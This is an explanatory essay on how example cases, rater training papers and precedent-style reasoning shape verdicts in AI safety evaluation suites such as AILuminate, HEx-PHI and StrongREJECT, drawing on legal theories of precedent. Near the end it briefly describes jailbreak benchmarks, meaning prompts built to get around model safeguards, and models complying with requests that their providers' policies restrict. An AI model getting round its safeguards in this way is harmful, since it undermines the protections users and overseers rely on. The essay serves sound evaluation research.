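# How the choice of example cases in AI evaluation suites shapes later judgments of model outputs

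## What an evaluation suite contains and where example cases enter it

An AI evaluation suite is a set of test prompts and a procedure for scoring the outputs. Companies run suites on their models and publish the results in release documents. Outside auditors and, increasingly, regulators also rely on results of this kind. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. A safety suite's result is usually an unsafe rate, the share of outputs that the scoring procedure labels unsafe.

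Any such number depends on examples that people chose: the prompts, the sample answers used to train human graders, and those used to train or instruct the software that now does most of the grading. Any of these can become an anchor case, an example that people or programs compare later outputs with, whether or not its designers meant it to set a standard.

### One prompt from start to finish

AILuminate, a safety suite for chatbots from the industry association MLCommons, is a useful example because its makers describe nearly every stage of it. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve hazard categories. Most are grim, but one, "specialized advice", covers ordinary questions about money, health, law and elections. Suppose a user asks whether to keep some savings in bonds or in an index fund. (This prompt is invented; the official ones are confidential.) The suite sends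 the question to the chatbot once, with no follow-up, and records the answer. Suppose the chatbot recommends the index fund and gives two reasons.

AILuminate's written standard treats financial advice as safe if the answer also warns that it may be unreliable and that the user should consult a professional. The warning can appear anywhere in the text, and raters are told to ignore whether the advice is correct. So that recommendation fails on its own but passes with a closing line about checking with a financial adviser.

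The official test has 12,000 prompts, a thousand for each category, so people cannot apply this rule to every answer. Instead, a scorer applies it. The scorer is everything that turns an output into a score, including the judge, its instructions, its rubric (the written criteria for grading), any examples, the scale and the threshold. AILuminate's judge is a group of judge models, which are language models that grade the outputs of other models, and their separate verdicts combine into one. Some of these models had extra training on responses that people had already labelled. Three raters marked each of those responses as violating the standard or not, and the majority decided the label. The other judge models are general-purpose models working from instructions.

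A judge model's verdict comes with a probability. Suppose a judge gives the bare recommendation a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues measure the judge's uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the labels "safe" and "unsafe". With natural logarithms, the entropy here is about 0.69, close to the maximum for two labels, compared with about 0.20 for a judge that is 95 percent sure. The designers adjust verdicts by a threshold on entropy. Moving the threshold can make the judge stricter, so that it misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, or more lenient, with the opposite effect. Other suites put the threshold on a numerical scale. HEx-PHI grades harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell count 4 and above as unsafe, so an answer graded 3 affects the unsafe rate no more than an answer graded 1.

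The rest is arithmetic:

unsafe rate = (number of unsafe responses ÷ number of all responses) × 100%

If 240 of the 12,000 answers are unsafe, the rate is 2 percent. The savings answer alone changes the overall rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it changes the rate for its own category by a tenth of a point, and the limit for the top grade, "Excellent", is a tenth of a percent. For the other four grades, AILuminate divides the system's rate by that of a reference system, which Ghosh and colleagues derive from the two best-scoring models among those that are small and fairly open. The same answers, with an unsafe rate of 2 percent, would earn "Fair" if the reference rate were 1 percent and "Very Good" if it were 5 percent.

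### Five places where an example can set a standard

The test prompts are already examples, each drawn from a much larger set of prompts that could have been used instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points this out and gives the case of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam writers chose numbers that make the sums easy, so a good result would not predict performance on larger numbers. Safety prompts narrow a concept in the same way. If every financial prompt in a suite concerned savings, "financial advice" would in practice mean advice about savings, and the suite would not detect a chatbot's reckless advice about loans.

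Test cases also include criteria for success, which can settle points that a written specification leaves open. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two engineers who read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the AI should handle unusual cases. An evaluation suite resolves this ambiguity, as the guide notes, but it does so in favour of whoever wrote the test cases, and the specification may stay as vague as it was.

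Human raters see example cases during training. *Training Packets*, from NCES (the statistics agency of the US Department of Education), describes how scorers are trained for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school test. A trainer reads aloud the description of each score level, and the scorers then work through "anchor papers", taken from a sample of real student answers, before going on to practice sets. For longer questions, the scorers must also pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes papers that cover the whole range of scores and, in some subjects, different levels within one score, such as a high "2" and a low "2". A scorer who has seen both knows roughly how much answers scored "2" can vary, which a single typical paper could not show. AILuminate's guidance for raters also contrasts two similar cases, on a smaller scale. A chatbot should not encourage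 a bank robbery, but it may write a scene in which one robber urges his accomplice to go through with it.

A judge model can receive example cases in its prompt when it grades. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to do this for a model that classifies text according to a written policy the user supplies. The policy should contain an instruction, definitions, criteria and four to six short labelled examples. The examples should fall close to the line, on both sides of it, which makes them borderline cases (cases that lie near the threshold or on which competent raters disagree). When a judge model grades a series of outputs in one conversation, its earlier verdicts stay in view and also act as examples, though nobody selected them.

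Sometimes the example is a target, such as a reference answer, which is an exemplary solution to one test prompt that the judge compares with the output. Anthropic also recommends writing a known good solution for each task to check that the task is solvable and that the graders work. Criteria fixed in advance can produce the wrong verdict when an output is better than anyone expected. Anthropic describes a test about booking a flight in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model got the customer a better result than the intended one, but the suite recorded this as a failure.

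The target can also be a whole model. If a judge compares outputs two at a time, twenty models make 190 pairs for every prompt. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to reduce this number, which the popular benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use. The designers pick one reference model and compare every other model only with it, which takes nineteen comparisons per prompt. A model's score is then its record of wins, losses and ties against that reference.

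Finally, example cases enter through the labelled data used to train a judge model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this process for traditional safety classifiers. Developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a policy, and train the classifier on them. The classifier never sees the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. Anyone who has a judge's prompt can read and replace the examples in it, but training examples have already shaped the model's parameters, so changing the policy means retraining the model. Outsiders often cannot inspect the training examples either. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's training data secret because a developer who could rebuild the judge could use it as a filter and score perfectly with a system that was not perfectly safe.

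A suite can use several of these. AILuminate uses at least four: its prompts, the illustrated guidance for raters, the reference system and the labelled responses.

### Three meanings of "anchor"

The literature uses "anchor" for three different things, which causes some confusion. One is the anchor papers of a school exam, which are deliberately chosen as fixed points so that a "2" awarded late in the marking means the same as one awarded at the start. Testing organisations worry about rater drift, a gradual change in how raters interpret unchanged criteria. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, a report from the American testing organisation ETS, describes sets of responses used to keep raters in line with the rubric at every score point.

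Researchers who rank language models use "anchor" differently, to mean the reference model that all the others are compared with. The term doesn't imply that the model's outputs are good or that they mark a particular level on a scale.

In psychology, anchoring is a bias that pulls a judgment towards a value seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. It can unintentionally affect raters even when their anchor papers are sound. For example, someone who has just read a brilliant essay may mark the next one differently as a result.

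### Why safety needs examples more than arithmetic does

Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim about the results. They use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. The phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's number equals the number in the answer key. Graders don't need examples of correct answers to apply this metric, though word problems may not be a good test of reasoning.

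Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that in many cases no objective label exists to show that a response is unsafe, so evaluators look for signs of harm, such as compliance with a malicious request or detail that someone could act on. Suites differ over which signs count and how much of them is enough. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the normative nature of safety benchmarks, which rest on a view of what is bad, whereas capability benchmarks describe how well a model performs. A more capable model can score worse on a safety benchmark because it can do things that an older one could not.

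Written rules don't settle every case. The OpenAI guide includes a sample policy against spam, which it defines as "unsolicited, repetitive, deceptive, or low-value promotional content". The policy labels "This tool changes lives" as allowed and "Buy gold rings here!" as spam. Someone who had only the definition would struggle to predict those labels. Each example has a heading ("vague benefit statement", "irrelevant ads"), but no heading explains why vague praise for a tool is not low-value promotion. A judge model that applies the policy to a new slogan will have little besides the labels to show where the line is. Policies on hate speech and medical advice are unlikely to need fewer examples.

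In testing theory, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. AILuminate's disclaimer rule can fall short of this standard because it passes foolish financial advice that carries a warning and fails sound advice that lacks one. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards their suite leaves out. A good grade for specialized advice is therefore evidence that a model includes warnings, but only weak evidence that its advice is sound. Yu and colleagues make the same complaint about proxy measures of harm in general, since halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual damage.

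Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which raters working separately give the same output the same grade. ETS (2010) puts the demand strictly: every rater must apply the rubric "in the same way every time". Anthropic builds agreement into its definition of a good task, one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Raw percentages can mislead here when one verdict is much commoner than the other. If two raters each call 90 percent of outputs safe, and do so at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa allow for this:

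κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two such raters who in fact agreed on 91 percent of outputs would have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between guesswork and unanimity.

Raters can agree closely even when their ratings don't measure what the evaluation is meant to measure. For example, they can agree almost perfectly on whether an answer contains a disclaimer, which is much of the appeal of a rule based on disclaimers. Raters who have all studied the same six graded answers will also tend to agree with one another, presumably even if the six were badly chosen, so agreement after training partly reflects the shared examples.

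Examples can clarify a standard or replace it unnoticed, and the two are easy to tell apart in extreme cases. In the American school assessment, according to NCES, a committee of educators and subject experts reviews the training samples before scoring begins and uses them to refine the scoring guide. An awkward paper therefore leads to a better written rule that anyone can read. Anthropic reports the opposite extreme from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of programming tasks. A task can ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check one particular place. An agent that follows the instructions exactly can then fail, because the requirement appears only in the tests.

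Most safety cases fall somewhere in between. AILuminate's approved story about bank robbers works somewhat like a precedent, supporting the same decision in similar cases. But suppose a robber in a new story explains, correctly and in detail, how to get past the alarm. The guidance lets characters say things a chatbot may not say in conversation, but it also forbids giving out uncommon knowledge that enables crime. A rater who passes the new story because it resembles the approved one has put the first rule above the second, perhaps without noticing the conflict.

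## How decided cases govern new ones

A rater who passes the new robbery story because the old one passed is following a precedent. If the old story is only an illustration, it supports passing the new one, but she can still fail it. If it is binding, she must pass the new story unless she can point to a difference that matters. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States work under binding precedents, and since the 1980s researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to work out exactly when an old decision settles a new case. Their answer is simple enough to use for counting how many cases an example settles, and it implies that for safety verdicts, the most obvious examples settle the fewest new cases.

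### Retrieve, compare, adapt, store

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by starting from the solution to an old one. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) credits Kolodner (1992) with outlining the processes a computer would need: retrieving an old case, adapting its solution and retaining the result. Before adapting the solution, the person or program also has to compare the retrieved case with the new one.

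A grader judging the chatbot answer that recommended an index fund without a disclaimer would first retrieve the most similar cases from a file of earlier verdicts. One might be an answer that recommended a pension plan, also without a disclaimer, and received a failing verdict. The grader compares the two and finds that only the new answer gives reasons. If reasons don't count under the standard, the old verdict carries over. If the suite uses a five-point scale and reasons earn some credit, the grader raises the old score by a point. The grader then stores the new answer with its verdict, so that it can serve as a precedent for later cases. Precedents accumulate this way, including mistaken verdicts along with sound ones.

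Two legal programs, HYPO and its successor CATO, illustrate how cases can be compared. Both deal with American trade secrets law, where one company accuses another of misusing confidential information. Prakken explains how they work in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. CATO reduces each case to factors, which are patterns of fact that tend to favour one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant obtained the secret by deception and weaker if anyone could reverse-engineer the product. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts thirteen factors for each side, which CATO arranges in a hierarchy. HYPO uses dimensions, which are features that can take a range of values, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret.

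Both programs generate the arguments that two good lawyers might make, without deciding who wins. In CATO, a lawyer may cite a precedent if it was decided for her side and shares with the new case at least one factor that favours her side. Her opponent can reply with a counterexample, meaning a citable precedent that was decided for his side. He can also distinguish her precedent by naming a factor that favours his side and is present only in the new case, or one that favours her side and was present only in the old case. Because one shared factor is enough, both lawyers will often have a precedent to cite, and the programs don't determine whether any of these precedents binds the judge.

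### When an old verdict forces a new one

Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, uses logic to study how decisions in particular cases generalise to constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom. The simplest model, known as the result model, rests on a fortiori reasoning, which argues from a weaker case to a stronger one. If a plaintiff won on certain facts, a later plaintiff must win on facts that are at least as good for her. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states the condition in terms of differences between the two cases, each of which must leave the new case at least as strong for the old outcome.

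In a safety suite the two sides are "unsafe" and "safe". Suppose that a precedent has a set U of unsafe factors and a set S of safe factors, and that the verdict was "unsafe". It forces the same verdict on a new case, with unsafe factors U′ and safe factors S′, exactly when

U ⊆ U′ and S′ ⊆ S

A precedent judged "unsafe" governs a new case if the new case has all of the precedent's unsafe factors and no safe factors that the precedent lacked. A precedent judged "safe" governs a new case if the new case has all of the precedent's safe factors and no additional unsafe ones. Nobody has to weigh the factors again, because whoever decided the precedent has already done so.

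An invented example with four factors shows how this works. Step-by-step detail in the response (D) and a user's stated intention to do harm (I) count toward an unsafe verdict, while fiction (F) and a warning against the act (W) count toward a safe one. Each factor is present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible cases. The approved robbery story has only F. The new story, in which a robber explains how to get past the alarm, has F and D. Because D is an unsafe factor that the approved story lacked, the old verdict does not decide the new case. The rater may still pass the new story, but she is responsible for that decision.

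Now suppose that raters have marked a flagrant response as unsafe, one with D and I and neither of the safe factors, F and W. A new case falls under this precedent only if it also has D and I and lacks F and W. Only one of the 16 cases does, and it is identical to the precedent. If the precedent had D and F, one factor on each side, a new case would have to have D and lack W, but I and F could each be present or absent, so the precedent would settle four cases. If the precedent had D, F and W, a new case would need only D, and the precedent would settle eight. That last verdict amounts to a rule that step-by-step detail is always unsafe, though the raters may have thought they were deciding one awkward story.

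The general formula, for a list of m unsafe and n safe factors, is that an "unsafe" precedent settles 2^(m − |U| + |S|) cases, where |U| and |S| are the numbers of unsafe and safe factors it contains. Every unsafe factor that the precedent managed without doubles its reach, and so does every safe factor that it overcame. The same case can have a very different reach if the raters decide it the other way:

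| Factors in the precedent | Cases settled if the verdict is "unsafe" | Cases settled if the verdict is "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| D, I | 1 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 8 |
| D, F | 4 | 4 |
| D, F, W | 8 | 2 |

The two numbers in a row always multiply to 16. A surprising verdict settles far more cases than one everybody expected. When the factors are evenly matched, as with D and F, the verdict settles four cases whichever way it goes. So borderline precedents settle more than flagrant ones, as long as the flagrant ones receive the obvious verdict. If a rater carelessly marked the flagrant case "safe" and everyone treated her verdict as binding, she would have declared all 16 cases safe.

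The gap widens as the number of factors grows. CATO's 26 factors would give about 67 million combinations if every combination were possible. A precedent that the plaintiff won with all thirteen of her factors and none of the defendant's would settle one of these combinations, while a precedent that she won with a single factor against all thirteen of the defendant's would settle half.

These figures count kinds of case, but a suite's outputs are not spread evenly across those kinds. If nine-tenths of the responses a judge sees are either flagrant or harmless, flagrant precedents will cover more of its work than the table indicates. They may also help show what a factor means. But few competent raters need a precedent to fail a flagrant response, so precedents are mostly useful for other responses.

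### Gaps, contradictions and separate issues

Precedents can easily leave a new case open. In Prakken's example, a plaintiff who had taken security measures won against a defendant who had deceived her, although she had disclosed the secret to outsiders and the information was obtainable elsewhere. Another plaintiff, with the same two weaknesses, lost to a defendant who had bribed her employee. A third plaintiff now sues over a bribe. She took security measures, but she had disclosed the secret and the product can be reverse-engineered. The deception case doesn't decide hers, because nobody deceived her and the defendant has reverse-engineering on his side. Neither does the bribery case, because she took security measures and the information is not obtainable elsewhere. Prakken calls these relevant differences and proves that, under the result model, a precedent forces its outcome exactly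 when there are none, so a lawyer can distinguish a precedent exactly when it does not bind.

The result model assumes that the winning side needed all its factors. Horty also offers a reason model, in which the decision-maker names a smaller set as sufficient. Suppose raters marked a response as unsafe when D and I supported that label and F opposed it. Under the result model, this decision settles two of the 16 cases. If the raters also recorded that the step-by-step detail was reason enough, it settles four under the reason model, because a new case no longer needs the stated intention. A label with a recorded reason can therefore settle more cases than a label alone, which is an argument for asking raters to write down their reasons.

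Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which a plaintiff loses with a stronger case than one that had won, so the precedents require both outcomes in a further case. The same could happen if raters marked a response with D and F as unsafe and later marked a response with D and I as safe. A new response with D alone would then be unsafe by the earlier verdict and safe by the later one. Under the result model, the contradiction affects only cases that both precedents govern. In Prakken's version of the reason model, an inconsistent set of precedents forces both outcomes in every new case. Human raters disagree often enough that a large collection of labelled responses probably contains many such pairs, so anyone who wanted to apply the logic literally would first have to resolve these contradictions.

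Bench-Capon and Atkinson raise a more basic objection in *Precedential Constraint*, that comparing whole cases ignores the separate issues within them. They argue that constraint works better issue by issue and is then closer to legal practice. The robbery stories support their argument. Under AILuminate's two rules, F bears on whether a response encourages a crime but not on whether it gives out knowledge that enables one. A grader who weighs all the factors together will let the fictional setting offset the instructions, which the guidance seems meant to prevent.

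Many features of a response also come in degrees, as HYPO's dimensions do. Prakken notes that it is often hard to tell which side a given value on a dimension favours, and he proposes a model that requires only knowing which direction of change strengthens the support for an outcome. This suits safety grading rather well, because a designer would only have to decide that four steps of instructions are worse than three, not whether three are unsafe in themselves. An "unsafe" verdict on a response with three steps would then require the same verdict on an otherwise identical response with four, but would leave the verdict open for one with two.

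### Binding cases and illustrative ones

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested, on two tasks, whether people and language models judge better when they have to follow precedent.

One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong). The correct answer was the moderators' actual decision. The other task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as one of two groups would. One group had often seen toxic posts but had never been a target, and the other had both seen them and been a target. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. Chen and Zhang recruited 95 participants, 35 through Reddit and 60 through the survey platform Prolific, and matched them to the groups whose decisions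 they were to reproduce.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the 15 past cases whose embeddings lie closest to the new one.
2. **Selection.** The participant or language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent, if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applying.
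3. **Decision.** The most common verdict among the selected precedents becomes the verdict on the new case. The closest precedent breaks a tie.

Participants don't control the last step. Even if one rejects all 15 cases, the tie-breaking rule bases the decision on the closest case. For comparison, other participants judged the same material using written rules, either the communities' published guidelines or, for toxicity, the instructions given to the original raters. Chen and Zhang also ran both versions with a language model, OpenAI's now dated gpt-4-turbo-preview.

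After sorting the 15 cases, each participant also gave a personal decision, which did not have to follow the cases he or she had just selected. These decisions formed a third set of verdicts, in which the past cases were only examples. The table shows the gain in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People, binding cases | People, cases as examples | Language model, binding cases |
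|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, never targeted | 16.7 | not significant | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | not significant | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | not significant | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | not significant | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 20.0 | 10.6 (not significant) |

In four of the five groups, binding precedents raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for the language model. In those groups, the same cases gave no significant gain when the same people were free to depart from them. The participants had read every case and said which were relevant, so apparently they could recognise a good precedent and still fail to follow it.

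A less psychological explanation is that the binding verdict is a vote over as many as 15 small judgments, whose errors tend to cancel out, whereas the free verdict is a single judgment. Both explanations favour the binding procedure, but the remedy depends on which is right. If people drift back to their own opinions, the designer has to constrain them, but if single judgments are merely noisy, averaging several free verdicts might work as well as the binding procedure.

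Some limits of the experiment make the conclusion less certain. The r/Coronavirus result for people rests on one batch of ten comments, and its p-value of 0.045 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Chen and Zhang compare each version of the procedure with written rules but do not report a direct test of binding cases against the same cases used as examples, and with samples this small, a gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The comparison with rules was also slightly unequal, because both toxicity groups worked from the same general instructions, while the past cases carried the ratings of the particular group that participants were trying to match. Presumably, some of the gain came from that extra information and would have been smaller with better rules.

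r/AmItheAsshole reverses the pattern. Binding cases gave no significant gain there, while the same cases as examples gave 20 points (p = 0.020). Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators are unusually permissive and tend to leave doubtful comments up, so that ambiguity, which past cases are supposed to resolve, matters less. That might account for the small difference between binding cases and rules. It does not explain why the participants did so much better once they could ignore their own selected precedents. Perhaps they had grasped the community's leniency as a whole, and a vote among individual removals and approvals could not express it. One group is too little to tell, but it is a warning against assuming that binding cases are always the safer choice.

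Chen and Zhang also tested how many past cases a judge needs by recalculating the verdicts as if the program had retrieved only one, three, five or ten. The results varied by group. Accuracy levelled off at around three cases in one toxicity group and five in r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten in r/Games. With very few cases, even a perfect selector sometimes had no correct precedent to choose. The stock of past cases limits how accurate the verdicts can be, however carefully the later steps are carried out.

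Most anchor cases in AI evaluation are non-binding. A human rater need not follow the most similar of her training papers, and a judge model need not follow the most similar example in its prompt. Chen and Zhang's findings for people suggest that such examples may convey less of the standard than their designers suppose. Whether this holds for language models is still an open question, because Chen and Zhang did not test the non-binding version on one. The 15 cases would not fit into a single prompt, so the model assessed them one at a time. Current models can fit all 15, so the comparison would now be easy to run.

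### The argument for case repositories

Feng and colleagues, including Chen and Zhang, want to use decided cases to guide the behaviour of AI systems in general. They propose a case repository, a collection of questions that people might ask an AI, each with a judgment on which kinds of answer are appropriate. They began with legal advice and collected 33 seed cases, many from a Reddit forum. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be. The company has millions of users, sells their data and runs advertisements.

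Twenty legal experts then met in six online workshops and discussed which of five types of response would suit each seed case: a notice that the question violates the content policy, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, or a follow-up question. The experts also explained what would change their minds. For the game company, it mattered where the company operated, whether minors played the games, and what the advertisers did with the data. GPT-4 wrote variations of the seed case that changed these details. In one the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect and keep it, and in a third they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of response would be, and correct variations that make no sense. Feng and colleagues expect some cases, such as those that lack key details, to make weak precedents.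 This concern also affects how designers choose cases for safety suites.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) gives the fullest argument for this approach. The main alternative is to train a model on written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where an AI grades outputs against a list of them. Caputo objects that a principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to supply the meaning from whatever its training data contained. A set of decisions about fairness gives the word some meaning, and the people who assembled the set know what it is, so they should be better able to predict how the model will treat a new case.

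Cases also make it easier for people to agree. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same result for different reasons or for no worked-out reason. Two people might agree that an online service should treat a twelve-year-old differently from an adult, even if one cares about the child's vulnerability and the other about the parents' authority. A committee that had to settle the principle first might never get to the case. A repository of cases also has the practical advantage that other models can use it, because it is stored outside the model, as Feng and colleagues point out. And when each decision names the precedents behind it, an auditor can see where two judges disagreed.

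This approach is still largely a proposal. When Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a model on such a repository. He discloses that he has since begun working with the team that proposed the repository. *Case Law Grounding* comes closest to testing the approach, but it measured how well the procedure reproduced a group's earlier decisions, a narrower question than whether an AI behaves well.

### Objections and the two ways out

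Reasoning from precedent assumes that past decisions were correct. Chen and Zhang explicitly treat earlier judgments as a reliable source of truth. This did no harm in their experiment, since the aim was to reproduce what the group would decide. But a safety suite is meant to test whether responses are dangerous, and raters who agreed last year may have been wrong. *Do precedents create rules?* argues that the assumption is inherent in precedent, because later courts must treat the earlier court's decision as correct. A suite has good reason to do the same, because scores from different months are comparable only if the standard stays fixed. Doing so also preserves errors, and the most harmful ones are surprising verdicts, because they settle the most cases under the a fortiori rule.

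A court with the authority to do so can overrule an earlier decision, which then no longer stands. Caputo cites the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs* (2022), which described adherence to precedent as a "norm but not an inexorable command" and overturned the right to abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established. Sunstein had once listed *Roe* among the fixed points of American law. Legislatures can also correct a court's reading of a statute. Evaluation suites have no settled hierarchy of this kind. A rater or a judge model normally has no authority to set an example aside, so the suite's owners have to relabel or replace it.

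Another objection is that similarity is itself a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where it does so because they are similar. Both require a test of sameness or similarity that cannot come from the cases themselves. According to Caputo, Sunstein concedes that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways. Caputo also recalls the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from the example alone which features of the act to copy.

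Every system described here has a way to determine which features of a case matter, usually chosen before the first case arrives. CATO uses a list of factors. Chen and Zhang's procedure uses a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model to pick the 15 cases that a participant will see. *Case Repositories* relies on a panel of experts, and Caputo objects that this builds their biases into the repository and excludes everyone else's views of what matters. He would let the public propose principles, have a language model generate cases that test them, and then let people decide those cases. That would widen the choice of features, but someone would still have to write the instructions for the model that generates the cases.

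When a precedent seems to fit a case but shouldn't govern it, the usual remedy is to distinguish the two, which works only if the system can express the difference between them. If D were missing from the list of factors, the two robbery stories would look identical, and the approved one would force a pass for the other. Adding a factor leaves more cases open. Suppose the designers add a third safe factor, that the information is in any public library. The precedent with D against F and W still settles eight cases, but there are now 32 possible cases, so it settles a quarter of them instead of half, and every case with the new factor is open. *Do precedents create rules?* treats this freedom to distinguish as evidence that precedents are something other than rules, since a rule that later judges could narrow whenever they found a new difference would be a strange one.

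Finally, cases can have more influence because they were decided early. Suppose a strict panel must decide a response with D against F and W, and a lenient panel must decide one with D against F alone. If the strict panel goes first and decides "unsafe", the lenient panel must do the same, because its case has the same unsafe factor and fewer safe ones. If the lenient panel goes first and decides "safe", the strict panel must follow, because its case has an additional safe factor. The same panels, with the same opinions, therefore fail both responses in one order and pass both in the other. The second panel can't distinguish its case, because no difference between the cases supports the opposite verdict, so it could reach that verdict only by overruling the first decision.

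*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes the same process more favourably. Courts build a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, each responding to the circumstances before it, and no court has to design the whole ranking in advance. This defence is reasonable for a legal system with many courts and appeals over many years, but weaker for an evaluation suite whose first few dozen verdicts may come from one small team in a short time.

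Voting reduces the advantage of the first case, since in Chen and Zhang's procedure it is only one of up to 15 precedents. Their precedents were a random sample of decisions the groups had already made, so none had followed from another. In a system that stores its own verdicts, one early decision can produce a dozen others that agree with it, and these then outvote any later exception. Overruling the early decision would still leave the decisions that relied on it in the file. To find them, the suite's owners would need a record of which precedents each decision relied on, which the selection step in Chen and Zhang's procedure produces.

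## How the cases in safety suites are chosen

Designers of safety suites tend to look for flagrantly harmful requests. They start from harms that AI companies already forbid, write or borrow prompts that ask for those harms, and remove prompts that reasonable people might disagree about. Borderline cases would be more useful as precedents, because they settle more new cases than flagrant ones do.

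### Categories from usage policies

Several well-known suites start from AI companies' usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the companies' models. HEx-PHI comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a paper on how further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and has eleven categories drawn from the policies of OpenAI and Meta. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, based HarmEval on the same two companies' policies, as listed in the HEx-PHI paper. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, took ten categories from OpenAI's policy alone. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, had GPT-4 condense four companies' policies into one summary, which several of the researchers used as a guide when writing prompts.

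Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose cases most narrowly, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their suite, StrongREJECT, tests jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. They compared five providers' policies and kept six categories of behaviour that every policy forbade and the latest models refused.

The companies whose models are under test supply the first definition of harm, so what can count against a chatbot depends on the details of their policies. HEx-PHI has a category for tailored financial advice, so it could include a question about whether to keep savings in bonds or an index fund, but that question fits none of StrongREJECT's six categories.

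Designers also leave out parts of the policies. OpenAI's policy restricted tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions. HEx-PHI omits all three categories because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 complied with most of the examples its designers tried. The omission could have a large effect on a score. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the highest harm grade on six of the 330 prompts, or 1.8 percent. If the designers had added 30 prompts for each omitted category and the model had received that grade on half of them, its rate would have been 51 out of 420, or 12 percent.

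The omission made sense for the paper's purpose, since further training cannot weaken a safeguard that doesn't exist. But other researchers now use HEx-PHI as a general test of safety, and it leaves out categories in which the models broke the written policy most freely.

Government rules can fill some of these gaps. Yu and colleagues describe AIR 2024, a suite whose categories come from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. Its makers compared three earlier suites with their list of categories. The broadest suite covered 71 percent of the categories at one level of the list. Automated decision-making was among the main omissions.

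### Written and borrowed prompts

Once designers have categories, they need prompts, and many take some from earlier suites.

| Suite | Number of prompts | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330, with 30 in each category | Conversations from Anthropic's adversarial testing, AdvBench, and four language models |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 110 include an image | The designers, who modelled 200 on AdvBench and a 2023 competition |
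| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55% new, 27% from HarmBench and the same competition, 18% from AdvBench |
| StrongREJECT | 313, with at least 50 in each category | 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, 10% from a set called DAN, the rest from other sources |
| HarmEval | About 550 | Written for the suite |

AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts generated by a language model, contributed prompts to three of these suites and served as a template for a fourth. Souly and colleagues found serious faults in it. For example, 24 of its prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so a single request accounts for almost 5 percent of any average over the whole set. Other sets contain unanswerable questions, such as one that asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer without saying what they are. Souly and colleagues checked every prompt they kept for such faults, but a tenth of their suite still comes from AdvBench.

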